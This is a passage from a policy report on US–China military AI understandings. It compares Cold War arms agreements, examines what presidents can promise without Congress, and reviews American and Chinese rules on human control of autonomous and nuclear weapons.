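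At first the pledge seemed to work very well. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that in June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. Their main evidence was a study by the American security company FireEye, which had tracked 72 hacking groups it suspected of working from China or for it. FireEye's monthly count of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

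FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the fall in intrusions to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge alone does not explain it. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye attributed the decline to several developments at the time. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, and by August 2015 newspapers were reporting that Obama was preparing sanctions. According to NDTV, Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought all of these had helped, but a senior American official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

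The pledge cannot have started the decline in intrusions, but it may have kept the numbers low for a while. The threat of sanctions probably explains part of the decline and why Xi agreed to the pledge. FireEye found 262 intrusions, 182 of them in American networks, but it could see only what its own customers and investigations revealed. Because its monthly chart shows active intrusions, a hacker who stayed in a network for six months would presumably be counted six times. Some groups may also have learned to hide better. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and still successful.

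The improvement did not last. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers.

The wording would have made a breach hard to prove in any case. The presidents banned theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. FireEye often found hackers taking material that could serve either purpose, such as navigation technology, and it could not always tell whether a group worked for the government, for a contractor or for itself. An investigator could catch the intruder but be unable to show that Beijing had "knowingly" supported theft for profit. Words like "major" and "involved" would make breaches of a promise about military AI similarly hard to prove.

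### New START

New START had most of what the AI understandings lack. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in April 2010, the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists the limits for each country: 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

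For about a decade both countries kept to the limits and inspected each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after the United States had armed Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. American officials then had less information. In their report for 2024, they concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

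The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, Liang reports. Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, which left a spoken statement in place of a ratified treaty.

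Making the agreement binding still helped. When Russia stopped cooperating, American officials could name the duty it was breaking and lawfully withhold their own data in return. The limits also lasted through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But a treaty depends on the continued support of both governments, and they did not arrange a successor in time.

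### Which arrangements worked

Earlier agreements did not consistently work better when they were legally binding. The 1991 withdrawals had no legal force, yet they removed more weapons from service than most treaties. The hotline and Incidents at Sea agreements were binding, but nobody ever enforced them in court, and they would probably have worked as political promises.

The better arrangements set concrete tasks. An operator had to send a test message within the hour, a captain had to keep his guns pointed away, and an army had to bring its shells home. Each government could see at least some of the results for itself, and the people who made the arrangement could order it carried out. The AI talks fall short on both points. The negotiators are finance and trade officials, who do not command the armed forces, and the promise of human control concerns what happens inside a command post,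 where the other side cannot look. Whether inspectors or technical methods could make that promise verifiable is a separate question.

Fear also helped produce these agreements. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline a few months after nearly going to war over Cuba, and wrote the naval rules after years of collisions. The United States and China have had no publicly known military accident that both blame on AI.

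### Why Cold War precedents may mislead

The 1963 hotline suited a crisis that lasted days. If two groups of armed drones exchange fire within seconds, most of the damage may be done before an officer has written the first message. Leaders could still use a hotline to keep the fighting from spreading, but preventing the first exchange would require rules programmed into the drones in advance.

A government may also be unable to give an accurate explanation in time. A ship's captain knows roughly what happened after a collision, but the operators of an AI system that fires on the wrong target may need weeks to find out whether the cause was bad data, enemy interference or a carelessly worded order. If the government sends a confident explanation within the hour, it could easily be wrong, and its rival would then be less likely to believe the next one.

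Ownership is different as well. The superpowers owned their warheads and could order them into storage, whereas private companies develop the most capable AI models, often for civilian customers, and armies adapt them. The same model may rank targets for an army and schedule appointments for a hospital, which would make it harder to withdraw than an artillery shell. Software also changes constantly, so an understanding about a system could be out of date after its next update.

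Finally, people tend to remember the precedents that worked. In November 1983, when the hotline was already 20 years old, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet commanders enough to put nuclear-capable aircraft on alert, yet neither leader used the line to ask the other what was going on. Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

These objections are stronger against agreements that would limit the technology itself than against rules about behaviour that both sides can observe. The Incidents at Sea Agreement does not mention ships' computers, and its ban on simulated attacks could apply to a drone as well as to a destroyer. American and Chinese officers could agree on how close an armed drone may come to the other side's crewed ships without first agreeing on what AI is or revealing whether a person or a program is flying the drone.

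## What can a leader promise without the legislature?

Without a vote in Congress, a US president can open a hotline for AI accidents or promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. To bind the United States to give up a class of autonomous weapons, the president would need two-thirds of the Senate or a law passed by both houses. Chinese law also requires a vote on the most important agreements, but the legislators answer to the Party that Xi Jinping leads.

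### Treaties and the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), two lawyers who had worked on Cold War arms treaties, doubted in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* that the Senate would approve it before the end of the century. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

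A treaty on military AI might need 67 votes in the Senate. In September 2026, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails for the most advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Even if all 17 would also support a treaty on weapons, it could still be 50 votes short.

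A president can also make a binding agreement and ask both houses of Congress to approve it as an ordinary law. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an agreement that capped American and Soviet missile numbers, as did Gerald Ford in 1975 with agreements that committed the United States to an early-warning system in the Sinai, between Egyptian and Israeli forces. *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites both cases and concludes that Congress could even authorise a president to rewrite an existing arms control treaty this way. The executive branch normally follows the office's advice.

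Some constitutional scholars, including Laurence Tribe, think that major agreements must go through the Senate as treaties. The Senate took the same position when it approved New START in 2010, declaring that any further agreement obliging the United States to make significant cuts in its forces must be a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* (2013) points out that such declarations generally state the Senate's opinion and are not enforceable law. Getting approval from both houses instead isn't obviously easier. A bill needs only a majority, but senators can usually delay one indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to end debate, and the House must pass it too.

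### The law on limiting American forces

The most important statute for AI agreements is section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). It dates from 1961, when Congress created an arms control agency and did not want it to disarm the country on its own authority. Except by treaty or by a further law, officials may not "obligate" the country to cut or cap its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner". The ban applies to anything they do "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". Each of the quoted phrases leaves a president some room to act without the legislature.

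The word "obligate" leaves a president the most room. The executive branch reads it as covering only legal duties, which would let a president promise to cut forces as long as the promise is political. Bunn and Rhinelander apply this reading to the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, arguing that George H. W. Bush broke no law because he never obligated the United States to withdraw anything. They add that the lack of a legal obligation was also a disadvantage, since either side could more easily change its mind.

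Spring and Dodge (2012) take the opposite view in *More Limits on U.S. Space Systems Unacceptable*, arguing that the statute also covers "non-treaty agreements" that limit American forces. They wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to oppose the Obama administration's plan for a non-binding code of conduct in space. But their summary of the statute leaves out the word "obligate", and that word is hard to reconcile with their reading. Their argument about the statute's purpose is stronger. If the executive branch is right, a president can avoid the Senate by adding a sentence that says the text is not legally binding, even if the armed forces then follow it to the letter.

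"Armaments" clearly includes an armed drone. It is less clear whether the term includes a program that recommends targets, but lawyers may not need to settle that, because the statute also covers limits on "the Armed Forces". They would still have to decide whether a rule about how forces behave counts as a limit on them. Spring and Dodge think that it can, and warn that under the space code, "when seconds count, decisions will take minutes." Presidents have acted on the opposite assumption. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for where American captains could point their guns, and it became binding without a vote in Congress.

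A rule that a person must approve certain attacks would amount to a ban on some weapons. Suppose the Navy buys a drone designed to keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link. If an operator must approve every strike, the drone could not strike in the situation it was built for. An agreement that never mentions numbers or types of weapons could therefore limit armaments as effectively as one that does.

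Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994 to the statute, which until then had covered any binding limit, however small. The section does not define the phrase, so the president's lawyers first decide what counts as significant, and Congress can object afterwards.

A president could try a more aggressive way around the statute by relying on the words "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". Read literally, they restrict only what officials do under powers that Congress has given them, so a president could claim to be acting under the Constitution instead. The 1994 amendment made this argument slightly easier by replacing "any other law" with "any other Act", since the Constitution is a law but not an Act. But presidents claim constitutional authority for most of their diplomacy, so on this reading the statute would restrain almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service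 treats the statute as a general bar on binding cuts made without Congress. That reading is safer because the Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise the armed forces and make rules for them.

### Three promises under the statute

Biden needed no vote to affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the statement created no legal duty. Trump could probably put the same statement in a binding agreement without a vote, because it doesn't limit the number or type of American weapons and the president already makes the decision to use nuclear ones. The promise that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 would be harder to make binding without a vote, because it also covers actions "informing" a decision. If it stopped the Air Force from installing warning software it wanted, lawyers would have to consider whether the loss was militarily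 significant.

A binding agreement between Washington and Beijing never to field weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval would obligate the United States to limit its armaments. Whether that limit was significant would depend on what the Pentagon planned to buy. In 2023 it began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly with China in mind. If a ban forced the Pentagon to scrap or redesign weapons on that scale, the president would need approval from the Senate or from both houses of Congress. The president could instead follow George H. W. Bush's example from 1991 and announce that the United States would not field such weapons as long as China did not either. The executive branch reads the law as requiring no vote on such an announcement.

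**An incident hotline** is the easiest promise to make without Congress, even if it is binding, because it requires officials to send and answer messages but doesn't restrict military forces. Bunn and Rhinelander note that presidents made the 1963 Moscow hotline agreement and a 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches without a vote in Congress. Trump could do the same with the incident channel he and Xi agreed to in September. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is also a good precedent for an agreement on how close armed drones may come to the other side's ships.

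### How Congress can respond to a political promise

A president who makes a promise with no legal force is still bound by existing laws and by Congress's control over money. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon planned to retire 50 Peacekeeper missiles and four missile submarines under START II, a treaty with Russia that had not yet taken effect. Congress banned spending on the retirements, at first to give the Russian parliament a reason to approve the treaty. It kept the ban for several years, then repealed it for fiscal year 2002, after George W. Bush took office. Under Obama, the House voted to block money for any nuclear reductions outside a binding agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents Need Flexibility on Nuclear Arms Reductions*.

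Congress could do the same to a president who promised to retire an autonomous weapon. It would have less control over a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches, because keeping the existing procedure requires no new money.

Congress can also demand time to review an agreement before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) calls this a "report-and-wait" law and notes that Congress has used it for non-binding instruments. The best-known case is the nuclear deal with Iran. Hoskinson (2015) reported that Secretary of State John Kerry told senators in March 2015 that the deal would not be legally binding and that the administration would not submit it for their approval. Two months later Congress passed a law that required the administration to submit the deal and gave members time to reject it. The deal survived because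 42 Democratic senators blocked the vote to disapprove it. Congress could write a similar law for agreements with China on military AI.

### What Congress has to be told

In 1972, after senators had discovered secret military commitments to several countries, Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the executive branch to report binding agreements. Amendments passed in December 2022 extended this duty to significant non-binding texts but exempted military ones. The State Department now has to send Congress the texts every month. The chair or the senior minority-party member of either foreign affairs committee can also bring a text under the law by asking about it in writing, even if the department thinks it insignificant, which gives one member of the minority party some power to find out what a president has agreed.

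The State Department does not appear to have publicly reported any AI understanding with China. It may have had nothing to report after the Lima and Shenzhen meetings, since the two governments are not known to have signed a text at either one.

The incident channel is more likely to involve a reportable agreement, because the two sides need a written record of who will call whom. The Treasury's role wouldn't exempt such an agreement, since other departments must send theirs to the State Department for reporting. Even if the channel began on 25 September, the day the White House announced it, the State Department's 120 days to publish a text would run until late January 2027, so the lack of a published text in December is little evidence that none exists.

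Another section of the U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress a report on arms control by 15 April each year, including a description of any negotiations under way. Whether the AI talks belong in the report depends on what the administration calls them. Jake Sullivan described the Lima statement as "nuclear risk reduction" and contrasted it with arms control, and Bessent presents the current dialogue as a matter of AI safety. An administration that wanted to tell Congress less could use such labels to leave the talks out.

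### Limits on talking to the Chinese military

Congress restricted what American officers may show their Chinese counterparts after a congressional investigation into Chinese spying. Under section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, the Secretary of Defense may not authorise any contact with the People's Liberation Army that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint combat operations, experiments in new ways of fighting, and access to the Pentagon's laboratories. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work.

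A serious conversation about military AI would touch several of the 12 areas in which US law restricts what the Chinese military may be shown. But the law doesn't ban talks on those areas, and it lets the Defense Secretary judge what exposure is inappropriate. The two militaries have held policy talks and exchanged visits for most of the time since it passed. In September 2024, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command. American officers could tell their Chinese counterparts that a person must approve a nuclear launch, and could discuss how to handle a drone accident, but they could not easily demonstrate the software that informs a launch decision or let Chinese engineers test it.

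The restriction would have allowed a Defense Department official to join the Geneva delegation in 2024 and discuss principles, so it can't explain why the Pentagon has been so inconspicuous in the AI talks. It may still make the Pentagon cautious, because any member of Congress who dislikes a meeting can ask whether it broke the law. The restriction applies to contacts by the armed forces, so it doesn't stop Treasury officials from meeting Chinese officials, although Treasury officials must still protect classified information.

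### How a president leaves an agreement

Presidents can usually leave an agreement more easily than they entered it. A political promise has no exit procedure. The US Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice, without asking the Senate, that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and members of Congress sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding whether he had the power to do this.

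Later presidents have taken this as permission. In his first term Trump left at least 12 major international agreements, including five treaties the Senate had approved (Taheran 2023, *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*). One was the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice the following May without warning Congress, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that Congress had no power to impose the delay.

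Taheran argues that Congress can limit a president's power to leave a treaty and that the Supreme Court should hear a case in which a president ignores such a limit. Congress has since passed a stronger limit, a December 2023 law that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could use the same wording to protect an AI treaty. This might not help China much, because under international law withdrawal depends on whether an authorised official gave notice, not on whether Congress agreed. If the president notified Beijing that the United States was leaving, the treaty would probably end between the two countries even while senators were still challenging the withdrawal in court.

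Senate approval protects a foreign government less than it first appears to. A treaty would survive a president who had no interest in it, which a spoken promise might not, but it would give less protection against a president who wanted to leave. Trump abandoned the non-binding Iran deal in 2018, and in 2019 he also left the ratified treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

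### What China's law requires

On paper, Xi has less freedom than Trump. China's constitution gives the power to approve treaties and "important agreements" to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 people that acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions. As president, Xi ratifies what the committee has decided. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the committee must vote on political treaties, such as those of peace and friendship; treaties on borders and extradition; agreements that conflict with Chinese law; and any agreement whose parties have said they will ratify it. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the rest. Ministries can sign lesser agreements and file them with the State Council.

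The law does not list arms control separately, but the committee approved China's entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. It would almost certainly vote on a binding ban on autonomous weapons too.

| Promise | What the US president needs | What Xi needs |
|---|---|---|
| A political statement on human control | No vote | No vote |
| A binding agreement on an incident hotline | No vote, but a report to Congress | Probably State Council approval, or a filing by a ministry |
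| A binding ban on a significant class of weapons | Two-thirds of the Senate, or a law | A vote of the Standing Committee |
| Leaving a binding ban | Formal notice; Congress may object | The same procedure that approved it |

A Chinese leader rarely risks losing these votes. The Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, sits with Xi on the seven-man committee at the top of the Party, which settles important questions before they reach the legislature. The Standing Committee's members occasionally resist on domestic matters. In April 1999 a change to the highway law fell one vote short, and they passed it six months later. No similar resistance to a treaty is known.

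Beijing can use legislative ratification to delay a treaty. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and its government later sent the treaty to the legislature, which has never ratified it. Chinese diplomats can truthfully say the treaty is under review. Most outside analysts think Beijing is waiting for the United States to ratify first. An American negotiator who insisted on ratification of an AI treaty could let China delay in the same way.

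### What constrains Xi in practice

Xi leads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. No court or legislature is likely to overrule a promise he makes to Trump. Outsiders know little about how he reaches decisions, but he has at least three reasons for caution.

Xi Jinping depends on officers to tell him what their systems do and to carry out what he promises, and he has been removing many of them. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of his two vice-chairmen on the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. The purges show how much power Xi has over the military, but they probably also make the remaining officers reluctant to admit faults in their systems, let alone discuss them with Americans.

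A promise can also make Xi look weak. He has presented China as an equal of the United States, and accepting a limit that seemed to come from Washington would undermine that image, particularly before the Party congress due in 2027. This may be why Beijing publishes calls for human control as Xi's own proposals and is slower to confirm American accounts of what he accepted.

Another reason, which doesn't depend on China's legislature, is secrecy. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies partly on hiding them, so its planners have more to lose from explaining how they would detect an attack and respond.

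Xi's freedom from domestic votes also makes his promises less credible. When a US president gets a treaty through the Senate, foreign governments learn that at least 67 senators accept it. Xi can approve or drop a promise alone, and nobody in Beijing could publicly demand an explanation. China has a different reason to doubt US promises, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 while Xi faces no term limit.

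### Does domestic law make promises vague?

American officials have admitted that the Senate affects the form of agreement they seek. Spring and Dodge quote Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official under Obama, explaining in January 2012 why the space code would not be binding: "I can't get anything ratified." The treaty rules surely help explain why no administration has offered China a binding ban on autonomous weapons.

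A non-binding promise can still be specific. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, the United States refused to count nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines under the treaty's limits, because inspectors could hardly tell them from conventional ones. Instead, the two governments issued identical statements promising to declare every year how many they planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and never to declare more than 880 each. To prevent the number from becoming a legal limit, they wrote that the declarations were "politically binding". The Congressional Research Service reports that the two governments kept exchanging declarations while the treaty was in force, even after the United States had withdrawn its missiles.

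Ronald Reagan went further in 1986 with the Stockholm accord on military manoeuvres in Europe, which he wanted to be only a political obligation even though it provided for notice of large exercises and on-site inspections. The Iran deal, more than 150 pages long with its annexes, limited how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much of it Iran could keep. None of these texts went to the Senate as a treaty.

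The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows that a ratified treaty can also contain little detail. George W. Bush wanted to announce nuclear cuts without a formal agreement, but he gave way when Senators Joe Biden and Jesse Helms insisted that significant obligations be submitted to the Senate as a treaty. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously. It had no detailed definitions of the weapons it limited and no means of verification, because the administration had not wanted them.

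China's behaviour is further evidence against the claim that leaders make vague promises because they fear their legislatures. Xi has less to fear from a legislature than Trump does, so if the claim were true, his wording should be more precise. But both governments have published vague statements, and after Shenzhen, Bessent's account was more specific than China's, although its wording kept changing.

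American politics may still indirectly discourage precise promises. If a president promises to give up a particular weapon, opponents in Congress can use the next defence bill to ban spending on carrying out that promise. They would find it much harder to forbid a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI. A president's advisers might therefore prefer vague wording on weapons that the armed forces want to buy. This does not explain the lack of detail about the incident channel, since neither Trump nor Xi needs a legislature's permission to publish how the channel will work.

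## Do national laws and military rules already require human control?

No published law in the United States or China requires a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, but it allows weapons to choose their targets if senior officials agree. American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. Chinese diplomats call for weapons to stay under human control, but China's armed forces don't publish the rules their officers follow.

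### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department order that the department can change without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version dates from January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits.

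The Department of Defense requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never clearly defined "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On that reading, a commander could meet the standard by confirming that the radars in an area belong to the enemy before launching a Harpy, even though the weapon would choose which radar to hit.

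A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must then approve it before forces use it. They consider whether it has passed realistic tests and whether lawyers have found it lawful. They also check that it will stop, or ask for instructions, if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander set.

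Many weapons are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Automatic guns such as the Phalanx are also exempt when they defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles and a sailor supervises them. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, but not the legal check, in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, even one that attacks people. In a February 2026 dispute, Anthropic, which supplied AI models to the Pentagon, wanted its contract to bar their use in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to "any lawful use". Anthropic would not have needed that clause if American law already prohibited such weapons.

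The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. The last exclusion covers most decision-support software, even when it recommends whom to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

Some weapons are on the borderline between semi-autonomous and autonomous because their crews don't use everything the software can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Pentagon fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they could act alone. If the weapon is a drone, for example, an operator selects each target because orders require it. A foreign government that captured the drone would find that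 it could select targets by itself, and would have to guess what the operator's orders were.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter against a hurried rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

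Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the previous update under Biden, was less concerned. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to put reliability first when choosing weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't fire on their own side, but less interest in slowing down one that works well and occasionally misidentifies a civilian boat.

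The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

Hegseth has prioritised speed. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials setting it up wrote in a memo on 30 November that if legislation doesn't come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

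Until now, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify them within 30 days of waiving the reviews, explaining why and for how long. Basumallik and colleagues note a gap in this rule, which doesn't require another notice if the Pentagon extends a waiver.

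None of these provisions lets the committees stop a waiver, and forces could use the weapon before the notice arrives. The public learns less than the committees. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Chinese officials can read the American rule, but there is no public list of the weapons that have passed review.

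### Nuclear weapons

In Lima in 2024, Biden promised Xi less than his own government already required. His administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024, about three weeks before the Lima meeting, the White House's framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions.

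The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the United States could have violated its own policy on early warning without breaking its commitment to China.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. A statement of policy carries no penalty, and "should not" is weaker than "may not". But a president can't repeal a statute alone, so the section is harder to undo than a posture review or a White House framework, which a new administration can replace at any time. Trump's June memorandum may already have superseded Biden's framework.

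All three texts allow AI a large role in warning and planning, as long as people remain involved. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the Pentagon and authorise most of its spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add to it. The Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

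Under the committee's text, people must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and end its attack. The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If an armed drone fired on a fishing boat, investigators could use those records to find out whether it had misread the boat's shape, movement or radio signal. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

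An amendment to a defense bill, pressed for by Senator Mark Kelly, would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Responsibility is a looser standard than control, since a commander can answer for an attack without having chosen its target, but the requirement would at least make it harder to blame the software.

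The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It also gave much of the testing of weapons under realistic conditions to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If that office doesn't have enough staff to do the testing, a rule that depends on it could become a formality.

The committee was firmer on nuclear weapons. Its proposal would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. If the ban became law, it would bind future presidents to the US commitment in the Lima statement until Congress repealed the law.

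The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. An AI program could therefore still work out which missile silos or command posts to hit, and with how many warheads, before a president approved the plan. Gillibrand's ban would have covered more of nuclear planning than either the Lima statement or the committee's text. It would also have been harder to apply, because planners already use computers to match warheads to targets and would have had to decide which programs count as AI.

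The House asked for less detail. Its version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would go further than Directive 3000.09 by extending the limits to mission planning and target selection. That could include software like Maven, which the existing reviews do not cover.

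The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, drawn from its own June draft and the House bill. The House released a text the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The legislation was still a bill on 9 December, as Zengerle reported in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (2026), so none of these rules was yet law.

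The committee's announcement does not mention the Senate's AI rules, so it is unclear whether they survived the negotiations. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which cover procurement and research, include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels but no general rule on human control. However, such a rule would normally come later, with the provisions on cyberspace and nuclear forces. The June provisions, including the nuclear launch ban, are best treated as proposals until they appear in the final act.

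### What China has published

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, China urged countries to keep weapon systems under human control, obey the laws of war and not seek "absolute military advantage". It also called on them, especially the major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. Biden and Xi used almost the same words in Lima three years later. The general sentence on military AI was therefore probably China's contribution, and Beijing conceded as little by agreeing to it as Washington did by agreeing to the nuclear sentence.

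The paper offers advice to all countries but sets no rules for what Chinese officers may do, and its wording can be read narrowly. In 2018 China listed five features of the lethal autonomous weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A 2022 paper used a similar list for "unacceptable" weapons and called other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and people can halt them at any time.

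China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and later showed a similar weapon of its own at an arms fair. The Harpy attacks only radars and doesn't learn, so it falls outside the 2018 description. It may not pass the 2022 test, because the original Harpy's crew could not call it back after launch. China has not publicly said how it would classify the weapon.

Later official statements have added little detail. In 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call for prudence in military AI, and Xi has spoken several times in 2026 of keeping AI under human control. Neither the initiative nor Xi's remarks explained what an officer must know before approving a strike or who may switch a weapon to automatic mode.

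China's armed forces must have rules on human control of weapons, because they field armed drones and have to tell people how to use them. The Central Military Commission issues regulations on developing and testing equipment. State media described new testing rules when they took effect in February 2022, but the press summary doesn't show which tests an autonomous weapon has to pass. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret one exists or, if one does, who can grant exceptions and how often commanders ask for them.

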